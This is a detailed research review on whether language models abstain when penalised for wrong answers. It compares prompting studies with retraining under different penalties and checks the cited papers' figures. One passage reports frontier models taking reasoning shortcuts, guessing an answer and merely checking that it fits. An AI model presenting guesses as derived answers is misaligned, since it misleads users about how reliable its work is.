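The penalties should cover the range in which the best decision changes. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 85% on each of another 20, 60% on each of another 20 and 10% on each of the last 20. If it estimates these chances accurately and maximizes its expected score, its results should follow the curve below.

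| Penalty λ | Confidence target t | Questions answered | Expected score | Expected score for always answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 80 | 55.6 | 39.6 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 60 | 34.8 | −81.2 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 40 | 8.8 | −685.2 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | −2,950.2 |

A model that always abstains scores 0 at every penalty, so a model that scores below 0 would have done better by always abstaining. A model that scores no higher than it would by always answering has gained nothing from the option to abstain.

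A flat curve is more informative when the questions are harder for the model. A model with accuracy a gains points on average by answering every question if the penalty is below a/(1 − a). At 96% accuracy this break-even penalty is 24, so a model loses little by answering everything under a penalty of 1 or 5. At 50% accuracy the break-even penalty is only 1.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) adds a check on individual questions. If a model's beliefs don't depend on the penalty, it should decline any question at a higher penalty that it declined at a lower one. Counting the questions it answers instead can reveal erratic decisions even when the average changes smoothly.

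### Tests in which the penalty changed little

Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with no penalty and with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. They used 1,319 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, 1,273 medical exam questions from MedQA and 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions. On MedQA, no model abstained in any of about 70,000 replies, although the models got 6% to 36% of the questions wrong.

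Mohamadi and colleagues write that every model's MedQA score was negative at penalties of 5 and above. This can't be right for a model with 6% wrong answers, which would earn 0.94 − 5 × 0.06 = +0.64 points per question at a penalty of 5. But at a penalty of 25, that model would lose an average of 0.56 points per question by always answering.

The results were different on GPQA. GPT-4o abstained on 4.91% of questions without a penalty and on 20.76% with a penalty of 100, while DeepSeek-Chat's abstention rate rose from 1.56% to 10.94%. Accuracy was only 24–74% on GPQA, compared with 85–96% on GSM8K, so these models abstained more where abstaining was worth more. They still abstained far too little. With a penalty of 100, GPT-4o should have answered only when it was at least 99% sure, yet it answered 79% of these very hard questions.

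Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that the models can abstain but have an "ingrained behavior" of answering that a prompt can't override. One of their transcripts seems to support this. Under a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that a GSM8K question about two people's salaries was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then answered 99,076.92, which the benchmark counts as wrong.

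But 99,076.92 is the correct total if both salaries rose by 40%, which is a reasonable reading of the question. Ambiguous questions and mistakes in the answer key distort scores much more when the penalty is high. If a model answers 100 questions correctly but the key is wrong on two of them, its score at a penalty of 100 is 98 − 200 = −102. Researchers should check the answer key before they treat results at such penalties as evidence of recklessness.

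A low abstention rate also doesn't show how confident the model was, so Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked models to state their confidence and compared it with their decisions. They used penalties from 0.1 to 100 on GSM8K, the Diamond subset of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of extremely difficult expert questions. The models again answered almost every question.

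Stated confidence also stayed about the same as the penalty rose. A rational model would behave this way, because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is correct and should change only the decision whether to give it. Wang and colleagues, however, present the unchanged confidence as part of the failure.

The table below gives results for four of the ten models reported on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Policy consistency is the share of the model's decisions that match the decision rule applied to its stated confidence. The last two columns give average points, scaled so that results at different penalties are comparable. The first is for the model's own decisions, and the second is for decisions the researchers made by applying the rule to its stated confidence.

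| Model | Mean stated confidence | Calibration error | Policy consistency | Points, own decisions | Points, rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | 0.403 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.479 | 0.192 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.119 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 0.935 | 0.816 | 0.492 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

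All ten models scored better with the rule. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models can often estimate their own uncertainty but don't act on those estimates. But all ten scores stayed below 0, the score for abstaining on every question. When answering loses points on average, even random abstentions raise the score, so the improvement doesn't show that stated confidence was useful. A better baseline would abstain equally often but at random.

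The models also seem to fail for different reasons. GPT-5-nano failed to act on its own estimates: it answered despite stating an average confidence of 51%, when a penalty of 10 or more requires at least 91% to justify answering. Qwen3-Next stated an average confidence of 94%, so answering was often consistent with its estimates. The estimates themselves were the larger problem, because the rule still lost 0.369 points when the researchers applied it correctly.

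Another measure shows how well stated confidence ranks answers. It averages the model's accuracy as the experimenter discards more and more of its least confident answers, so a random ranking would give the model's ordinary accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.049. Its accuracy must have been at least 0.066, because its mean confidence was 0.907 and the calibration error of 0.841 can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Its stated confidence therefore ranked its answers no better than chance. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.533, well above its accuracy of about 0.39 (assuming it was overconfident at every confidence level), so it did have useful information that it failed to use.

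### Tests in which models followed a threshold

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option questions and first required the model to answer every one. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. They recorded the probability the model gave its chosen option, then used a separate set of questions to rescale that probability to match the model's accuracy as closely as possible.

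They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would decline, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or topic.

In the last stage, the prompt stated a confidence threshold, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. It told the model to silently estimate its chance of being right and to answer if the estimate was above the threshold. Otherwise, the model was to output "5", which meant asking an all-knowing "oracle" for advice. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its decisions depended about equally on the threshold and on its earlier confidence.

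GPT-4o responded to the threshold but didn't follow the instruction accurately. Moon points out that it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so a rational model would have answered every question. In the statistical model that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to the decisions, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only 46%.

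GPT-4o's abstentions also did little to avoid errors. When abstaining first became an option, it gave 300 correct and 134 wrong answers and declined 566 questions. It had previously answered 637 correctly. If those included the 300, it declined about 337 questions that it could answer and 229 that it couldn't. These abstentions would raise its score only if the penalty for a wrong answer were above 337/229, or about 1.5. Its rescaled probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so abstaining only on the questions with the lowest probabilities would have worked much better.

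To get causal evidence, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. They computed the average difference in activations between 25 questions the model answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it answered correctly with much lower confidence. Adding this difference while the model responded to 500 other questions should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions with no change to its activations, 66.5% with the strongest subtraction, and 7.0% with the strongest addition.

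It isn't clear that the intervention changed only confidence. The two groups of questions were chosen by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the option to abstain. The difference in activations between the groups therefore includes the model's inclination to abstain, and adding or subtracting it would change the abstention rate even if confidence played no role. A further analysis attributes 67% of the effect to confidence, but its measure of confidence also includes the probability of abstaining. A stronger test would compute the difference from the first stage, when the model had no option to abstain.

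The choice of models and prompts also favoured a positive result. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and used one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second stage. These choices make sense for studying how abstention works when it occurs, but the results don't establish how often models abstain under ordinary wording. Llama, and Gemma with the discarded prompt, behaved much like the models tested by Mohamadi and colleagues.

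### Three skills behind one decision

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if responding to a penalty takes three skills: converting the penalty into a confidence threshold, estimating the chance of being right, and comparing the two to decide whether to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues required the model to do all three after a long chain of reasoning about the question itself. Kumaran and colleagues supplied the threshold, told the model to estimate its confidence, and reduced its response to a single digit.

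*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested some of these skills separately in six models from 2024. In one condition, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point. Abstaining was then never worse than answering, so a model didn't need to estimate its confidence to decide. Yet the models abstained on only 6–42% of GPQA questions. When offered a plain gamble on one of four boxes instead, with the same payoffs, they declined 93–99% of the time.

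Neither poor self-knowledge nor an inability to understand payoffs can explain this difference. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models can't combine several skills in one task. A habit of answering questions would also produce the difference, because it wouldn't affect the gamble, which contains no question.

They also used a separate prompt for each step, so that the model answered the question, then estimated its confidence, then decided whether to submit the answer. With +1 for a correct answer and −8 for a wrong one, separate prompts raised the average GPQA score from −3.47 to −1.31, while listing the same steps in a single prompt left it almost unchanged at −3.43. GPT-4o's score rose from −3.21 to −0.05 with separate prompts. But most models still scored well below 0, probably because they stated too much confidence in wrong answers.

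Moon ran the most complete set of tests, on 12 checkpoints from four families of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. He used a scoring rule from a 2026 *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer, and the confidence target t for an abstention. An answer with probability q of being correct earns q points on average, so answering is the better choice when q is above t. The same choices are best under a wrong-answer penalty of λ = t/(1 − t).

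Stating this rule with a target of 0.75 produced an average abstention rate of 20%. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised it to 91%. With this line, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect, lowering abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points. In the worst checkpoint, 40% of questions had at least one reversal, in which the model declined a question at one target and answered it at a higher one.

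The models that already abstained on more than 90% of questions had little room to abstain more. But Moon tested four other open models that abstained on 38–66% of questions with the added line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points. Other changes in wording had much larger effects at the same target of 0.75. Stating the rule as a penalty of 3 points gave 24% abstention, two paraphrases gave 35% and 10%, and a line that permitted "I don't know" without stating a target gave 55%.

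An experimenter who compared only the original prompt with the one containing the extra line would have seen a 71-point increase in abstention and might have mistakenly attributed it to the scoring rule. Comparing results across a range of penalties makes this error detectable.

Moon then removed the need for self-knowledge by showing each model its own answer and stating the probability that it was correct, which he varied from 20% to 95%. He also gave the scoring rule and asked whether to submit or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. When he removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.182. Checkpoints in the Tulu 3 family rose from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51.

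The models did have some usable information about their own accuracy. Moon asked each model in a new conversation whether its answer was correct, used known answers to convert the reply into a probability, and applied the target himself. This procedure answered 46% of questions at a target of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, with accuracies of 71%, 82% and 89%. It was less reliable when he calibrated it on one set of questions and used it on another. When he calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied a target of 0.75 to PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, it scored lower than abstaining on every question would have.

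The table sets out how each study handled the three skills.

| Study | Threshold | Confidence | Action | Did abstention follow the stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Model derives it from the penalty | Model estimates it | Answer or "I don't know" | Hardly, except for some models on GPQA |
| Wang and colleagues | Model derives it from the penalty | Model states it in some prompts | Answer or abstain | Hardly |
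| Kumaran and colleagues | Prompt states it | Model estimates it silently | Output one digit | Yes, but inaccurately |
| Wu and colleagues, plain gamble | Model derives it from the payoffs | Follows from the number of boxes | Choose a box or decline | Mostly |
| Moon, own answer shown | Prompt states it | Prompt states it | Submit or abstain | Hardly |

Deriving the threshold is therefore probably not the main difficulty, because Moon stated it and his models still did not follow it. Differences between models may matter more. GPT-4o followed Kumaran and colleagues' thresholds and was also the model most responsive to penalties on GPQA. Moon says that Kalai and colleagues report that four frontier models abstained more as the target rose, although at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question. On comparable questions, Moon's small models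 showed no detectable increase in abstention between those two targets.

### Models released in 2026

None of the models that Mohamadi, Wang, Kumaran or Moon and their colleagues tested came out in 2026, so their flat curves may not describe current systems. Some newer evidence comes from *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, in which Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for shortcuts in scientific reasoning, for example guessing an answer and checking only that it fits the question. On a set of hard mathematics problems, abstention rose from 0% to 27.3% when they added an instruction that discouraged shortcuts and allowed the model to abstain if it had no valid derivation.

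An abstention rate of 0% under an ordinary prompt doesn't prove that a model can't abstain. With the instruction, wrong answers fell from 49.4% to 35.4%, but accuracy also fell, from 50.6% to 37.3%. The instruction removed nearly as many correct answers (13.3 points) as wrong ones (14.0 points), so accuracy on the questions that the models answered hardly changed (50.6% before, 51.3% after).

This pattern would suggest poor self-knowledge if the instruction had been to avoid errors, but the instruction was to abstain without a valid derivation, even when a guess was likely to be right. According to an automated checker, the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%, while the share that were correct but reached by shortcuts fell from 9.4% to 2.1%. The models therefore seem to have had some ability to tell which answers they had derived. Ren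 and colleagues stated no penalty and changed two instructions at once, so their result can't replace a test with several penalties.

To measure the effect of the incentive, researchers would have to give each model the same questions under several stated scoring rules. A benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers under a single rule can't replace this experiment. AA-Omniscience, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, ranks many models under one such rule. A model may score well on this kind of benchmark because it knows more or because it better judges when to abstain.

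### Interpreting a flat curve

Mohamadi and colleagues interpret a flat curve as a habit from training, which fits the incentive explanation better than the capability one. The other main interpretation is that the model has no usable confidence estimate, which is a capability cause. For example, if the model estimates a 99.5% chance of being right on every question, answering everything is rational by that estimate even at a penalty of 100.

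An experimenter could distinguish them by supplying more of the decision in each condition. The questions and penalties stay the same throughout.

| Condition | What the prompt contains | What it means if abstention first follows the penalty here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question and penalty | The model has all three skills |
| 2 | Question, penalty and the resulting threshold | It could not convert the penalty into a threshold |
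| 3 | The same, plus the model's measured success rate on that question | It could not estimate its own confidence |
| 4 | The same numbers, without the question | It can compare the numbers but doesn't do so when it has a question to answer |

The success rate given to the model in condition 3 would come from repeated forced answers collected beforehand. If the model still answers when told that its success rate is 20% and the threshold is 90%, poor self-knowledge can't be the only reason for the flat curve. If it starts to abstain correctly, the habit explanation becomes much less plausible, because a strong habit of answering should persist even with that information.

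A model that succeeds only in condition 4 might have a habit of answering, or it might be unable to handle a question and a calculation together, as Wu and colleagues suggest. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could add a condition that shows the model the question with another system's answer and that system's success rate, then asks whether to submit the answer under the same penalty. The amount of reading and arithmetic is the same, but the model has no answer of its own to withhold. If it decides correctly about the other system's answers but recklessly about its own, that would suggest a habit.

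Moon's tests approximate conditions 3 and 4. The Tulu 3 checkpoints responded to the numbers when shown them alone but almost ignored the target when they saw their own answers, which suggests either a habit or an inability to combine the skills. This evidence is imperfect because these checkpoints gave about as much weight to their own opinion of the answer as to the probability in the prompt. The OLMo 3 checkpoints relied almost entirely on the stated probability and still failed to apply the target, so poor self-knowledge is unlikely to explain their failure. For large commercial models, the closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, whose six models answered most GPQA questions even though a correct answer earned nothing.

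Even clear evidence that a model answers out of habit would not show what caused the habit. Accuracy-only rewards could produce it, but so could supervised fine-tuning on examples in which the assistant always answers. To find out whether the reward is responsible, researchers have to change it and retrain the model.

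## Retraining the same model under different penalties

The most direct test of the incentive explanation is to train several copies of one model from the same checkpoint on the same questions, changing only the penalty for a wrong answer. If the copies trained with a penalty make far fewer errors but retain as much knowledge as the others, missing knowledge can't fully explain the errors the other copies make.

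### How a penalty acts during training

Most of these experiments use GRPO or a close variant, which samples several answers to the same question and makes each answer more likely if it scores above their average and less likely if it scores below. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question: two correct, four wrong and two "I don't know". The table shows how far each kind of answer scores above or below the average.

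| Reward | Group average | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Three-way, λ = 0.25 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Three-way, λ = 1 | −0.25 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

The accuracy-only reward discourages abstentions and wrong answers equally. A penalty of 0.25 for wrong answers discourages abstentions less, and a penalty of 1 encourages them.

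In general, if c of the G answers are correct and w are wrong, the average is (c − λw)/G. An abstention scores 0, so it is above average when λw > c, which is the same as

c/(c + w) < λ/(1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the confidence target, and the left-hand side is the share of attempted answers that are correct, which estimates q. During training, the algorithm therefore estimates the model's chance of being right from the model's own samples. After training, the model answers a new question once, without seeing what its other seven answers would have been. It can abstain on the right questions only if its internal state or the wording of the question indicates that it is likely to be wrong.

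### What to hold fixed and what to measure

Every copy of the model needs the same starting checkpoint, training questions, optimiser settings and number of training steps. If the prompt states each copy's penalty, the copies differ in their instructions as well as their rewards. Researchers can check how much the instructions matter by trying the different prompts on the starting checkpoint before training.

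They should then measure:

- forced-answer accuracy for every copy;
- coverage;
- the number of correct answers lost for each error avoided;
- the same figures on questions unlike the training questions, to see whether the behaviour transfers.

The number of correct answers a model loses by abstaining should be compared with the number it would lose by abstaining at random. A model with accuracy a that abstains at random loses a/(1 − a) correct answers for each error it avoids, which is 1 at 50% accuracy and 9 at 90%. Losing one correct answer per error avoided is therefore no better than chance at 50% accuracy, but much better than chance at 90%.

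The retrained models can also be compared with an ideal model, which has an exact estimate of its probability q of answering a question correctly and declines when q/(1 − q) is below the penalty λ. If λ rises from 2 to 5, the questions the ideal model newly declines should be those on which it would give between two and five correct answers for every wrong one.

### Logic puzzles

Mohamadi and colleagues found that leading models hardly responded to stated penalties. They also trained smaller models with the three-way reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each puzzle has five to seven inhabitants who make statements about one another, and the model must work out which are knights. They trained one copy of the model at each of six penalties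 (0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20) and tested the copies on 10,000 new puzzles.

Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. The paper reports error rates below 2% for every penalty of 1 or more, but its other figures suggest 3% to 4% for a penalty of 1. The model trained with that penalty solved 77.5% of the puzzles, abstained on 19.5%, and was right about 95% of the time when it answered. A rate below 2% fits the larger penalties better. The model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle.

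One figure caption gives error rates of 10–15% for penalties of 10 and above, which can't be right. With a 20-point penalty per error, a copy that got 10% of its answers wrong would score below −1 per puzzle, but the copy trained with a penalty of 10 scored +0.559 on that scale.

At a penalty of 1, the model lost about one correct answer for every two errors it avoided. Abstaining at random would have lost more than five correct answers for every error avoided, so the model chose well which questions to abstain on.

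Mohamadi and colleagues trained the zero-penalty copy with slightly different settings, so comparisons with it are not perfectly controlled. The other copies lost extra points for badly formatted answers, in proportion to λ. This deduction disappears at λ = 0, so the zero-penalty copy needed different settings to keep its answers in the required format. The change in settings is unlikely to account for a fall of more than ten points, but comparisons among the non-zero penalties are better controlled.

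A bigger concern is that abstaining well on puzzles doesn't show that a model can recognise which facts it lacks. A model can check a proposed solution against every statement in the puzzle and reject it if it finds a contradiction, but it has no similar way to check a person's birthday.

Abstaining on a puzzle may also mean something different from abstaining on a factual question, because more time might have produced a solution to the puzzle, but reasoning cannot recover a birthday that a model never learned. Mohamadi and colleagues cut off each response at 4,096 tokens (the chunks in which the model writes text), and the prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it could not finish in time. Before training, the model hit this limit on 90% of the hard puzzles. In 59% of the 44 abstentions they examined, the model gave time or effort as the reason, for example "This is taking too long."

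### Mathematics

The second experiment used Qwen3.5-4B and the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. All copies of the model started from the same checkpoint, which had already learned the answer format. The table gives averages over 16 attempts at each of 2,538 validation problems. The columns on lost answers and the ideal range are calculated from these averages.

| Penalty λ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct answers lost per error avoided, compared with λ = 0 | The same, compared with the row above | Ideal range for the row-by-row figure |
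|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0–1 |
| 2 | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 0.50 | 9.2 | 1–2 |
| 5 | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 1.07 | 4.8 | 2–5 |
| 10 | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 2.95 | 7.6 | 5–10 |

Training with a penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and reduced correct answers by less than one percentage point. With a penalty of 10, the model lost almost three correct answers for each error it avoided, far fewer than the 7.7 it would have lost by abstaining at random. Losing three correct answers to avoid an error is worthwhile when each error is penalized 10 points.

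Three of the four row-by-row figures are in the ideal range. The exception is the step from 1 to 2, where errors fell by only 0.2 points, so a small difference between the two training runs could have put that figure outside the range. Together, the figures are fairly strong evidence for the incentive explanation, because the model's willingness to answer changed by roughly the amount each penalty justified.

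Some of the improvement had nothing to do with abstaining. The researchers counted badly formatted answers as wrong, and these fell from 1.59% at a penalty of λ = 0 to 0.21% at λ = 1, which accounts for about a quarter of the fall in errors. In each run from λ = 0 to λ = 5, about one percentage point of the error rate came from correct answers that were marked wrong because they used a different notation.

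The copies also differed in how long they trained. Mohamadi and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest reward from each run, which came after 110 to 150 steps. They chose it using the same problems they used for the final results, which probably makes every copy look slightly better than it would on new problems.

The copy trained with a penalty of 1 abstained in at least half its attempts on 154 problems. The zero-penalty copy solved only 33.6% of these, compared with 88.5% of all problems. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 abstained that often on 878 problems, and the zero-penalty copy solved 75.2% of them. Many of those abstentions gave up correct answers, but that success rate is still below the 91% needed to justify answering under a penalty of 10.

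The training prompt stated each copy's penalty, so the wording could have contributed to the differences in abstention rate between copies. Another run suggests it contributed little. The researchers trained a single model on penalties that changed from question to question and stated the current penalty in the prompt. The model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the stated penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies.

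### Questions about facts

Mohamadi and colleagues' third experiment used MedMCQA, which contains four-option questions from medical entrance exams. These questions mostly depend on knowledge, so they test hallucination better than puzzles do. This was also their best-controlled comparison, because every copy of Qwen3-1.7B started from the same checkpoint and trained for the same number of steps. Before the penalty training, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 changed the model's abstention rate only from 6.6% to 5.9%, so the prompt can't explain the results.

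With no penalty, the model got 50.1% of the questions right and 49.9% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got 31.9% right and 21.9% wrong. With a penalty of 5, it abstained on about 93% of the questions and got 6.3% right and 0.9% wrong. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on nearly every question.

With a penalty of 1, the model lost 0.65 correct answers for each error it avoided, compared with 1 for random abstention. Some loss is unavoidable on multiple-choice questions because some correct answers are lucky guesses. A model that knows a third of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest gets 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2 of the questions right. If it abstains on everything it doesn't know, it loses lucky guesses on 1/6 of the questions and avoids errors on 1/2, or one correct answer lost for every three errors avoided. The real model was about halfway between this ideal and random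 abstention.

Changing the reward therefore removed most of the errors but also many correct answers, as one would expect of a model that is poor at telling its guesses from its knowledge. Incentives and capability both seem to be partly responsible here, since the model also guessed because the original reward favored guessing.

Wei and colleagues got a better result on open questions, where lucky guesses are rarer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, once with the three-way reward at λ = 1 and once with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The second reward is equivalent to an accuracy-only reward under GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so scoring both wrong answers and abstentions −1 has the same effect as scoring both 0.

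Without access to documents, Llama answered 63.3% of questions incorrectly after accuracy-only training and 20.5% after three-way training, averaged over CRAG and three other question sets. Its accuracy was 36.7% and 31.0%, respectively. Compared with accuracy-only training, three-way training therefore prevented about seven or eight wrong answers for each correct answer lost.

The next table compares these results with the medical ones. It includes two models from *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026). In that paper, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues trained on about 8,000 MedMCQA questions, fixing the score for a wrong answer at −1 and varying the score for an abstention, r. The Jha rows compare the lowest r with a higher one.

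| Study and model | Questions | Wrong | Correct | Correct answers lost per error avoided | Random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B, λ = 0 and 1 | MedMCQA | 49.9% → 21.9% | 50.1% → 31.9% | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| The same copies | MedQA, not in training | 47.5% → 32.8% | 52.5% → 42.8% | 0.66 | 1.11 |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite-3.3-2B, r = −0.5 and 0 | MedMCQA | 50.8% → 6.0% | 49.1% → 15.0% | 0.76 | 0.97 |
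| Jha and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, r = −0.5 and 0.3 | MedMCQA | 39.3% → 10.3% | 60.6% → 48.0% | 0.43 | 1.54 |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy-only and three-way | Average of four sets | 63.3% → 20.5% | 36.7% → 31.0% | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy-only and three-way | Average of four sets | 70.6% → 12.9% | 28.6% → 18.6% | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Every model did better than random abstention, though Granite only slightly. The behaviour also transferred to new questions. The exchange rate was nearly the same on MedQA and MedMCQA, even though MedQA's questions are long descriptions of patients, with a median of 114 words against 11 in MedMCQA. Llama was trained only on CRAG, but on Natural Questions its errors fell from 52.6% to 30.9%, while its accuracy fell only from 47.4% to 43.8%.

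The averages obscure a large drop in Llama's accuracy on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Accuracy there fell from 16.4% to 8.2%, while the error rate fell from 83.6% to 16.0%. The ratio of errors avoided to correct answers lost still looks good, but a user would have lost half the correct answers.

Penalty training also reduces errors in a larger model, though by less. For Llama-3.3-70B, Wei and colleagues report that the average error rate fell from 28.6% to 21.0% after three-way training, while accuracy stayed at about 51%.

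#### Varying the reward for abstaining

If a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, an answer with probability q of being correct scores 2q − 1 on average. Answering is better than an abstention worth r points when q > (1 + r)/2. Raising r therefore has the same effect on the best decision as raising the penalty for wrong answers. For example, r = 0.5 corresponds to a confidence target of 0.75, as does a penalty of 3 when abstaining scores 0.

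Wei and colleagues also varied r, using Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents. The table shows their results beside those of Jha and colleagues. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Points for abstaining, r | Confidence target | Granite-3.3-2B, MedMCQA | Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | – | – | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 |
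| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 57.7 / 26.9 / 15.4 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | – |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | – | – | 50.5 / 15.8 / 33.7 |

Abstentions rise and errors fall with r in all three models. The top Granite and Qwen cells also match the theory's prediction. At a target of 0.25, even a blind guess among four options is no worse than abstaining, and neither model abstained.

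The effect of the reward for abstaining depends heavily on the model. With a neutral reward (r = 0), Granite abstained on 78% of questions and Qwen on 16% of the same questions. A researcher who tested only one of them could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much a neutral reward harms models in general.

Jha and colleagues used only about 100 test questions, so a typical percentage in their results has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. The drop in Qwen's error rate from 39.3% to 10.3% is far too large to be due to chance, but the smaller changes might be.

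Their results also show why the copies should be compared with one another as well as with the original model. Before training, Qwen got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong when given an "I don't know" option. After training at r = 0, it got 55.7% right and 27.0% wrong. Its accuracy fell by nearly ten points while its error rate barely changed, perhaps because the training damaged its performance in some other way or because the test was small.

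Training Granite with r = −0.25 reduced its errors on mathematics problems from 54% to 34%. The trained model never abstained, so the whole improvement came from solving more problems, with accuracy rising from 46% to 66%. Judging by errors alone, one would have mistaken this gain in capability for an effect of the abstention reward.

### Checking that the knowledge is still there

None of the three studies above required the penalised models to answer every question. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence on this point in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They trained Qwen3-8B with a different reward, which gave a response 1 point if another model found no contradiction between it and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. An abstention contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a correct answer.

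A model optimised only for this reward would abstain on everything. Chen and colleagues prevented this by adding a second term to the training objective, which penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Their design therefore doesn't correspond to any particular confidence target, and how often the model abstains depends partly on the strength of the second term.

They trained on ordinary user requests and tested on PopQA, which has short factual questions, and on GPQA. The table gives results when the model could abstain, then its accuracy when it had to answer. The correct-answer figures are calculated from the reported error rates, abstention rates and accuracy on attempted questions.

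| | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Correct | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Abstained | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |
| Forced-answer accuracy | 20.2% | 20.6% | 48.2% | 48.8% |

These results are close to what the incentive explanation predicts. Wrong answers became abstentions, the model still gave most of its correct answers, and forced-answer accuracy stayed level. On PopQA, the model lost about one correct answer for every 18 errors it avoided.

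The forced answers also show how many correct answers the model lost by abstaining. On PopQA, it got 20.6% of questions right when it had to answer all of them and 18.0% when it could abstain. If its other answers stayed the same, abstaining lost it only 2.6 percentage points, so it would have got about 5% of the declined questions right. The same calculation for GPQA gives about 17%, which is no better than guessing among four options.

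Chen and colleagues did not include a copy trained with an accuracy-only reward. The nearest comparison is a copy trained on the same requests but rewarded by a model that judged overall quality. Its average error rate on the two sets was 58.4%, compared with 60.6% before training and 27.6% with the factual reward. More reinforcement learning was therefore not enough by itself to produce the improvement seen with the factual reward.

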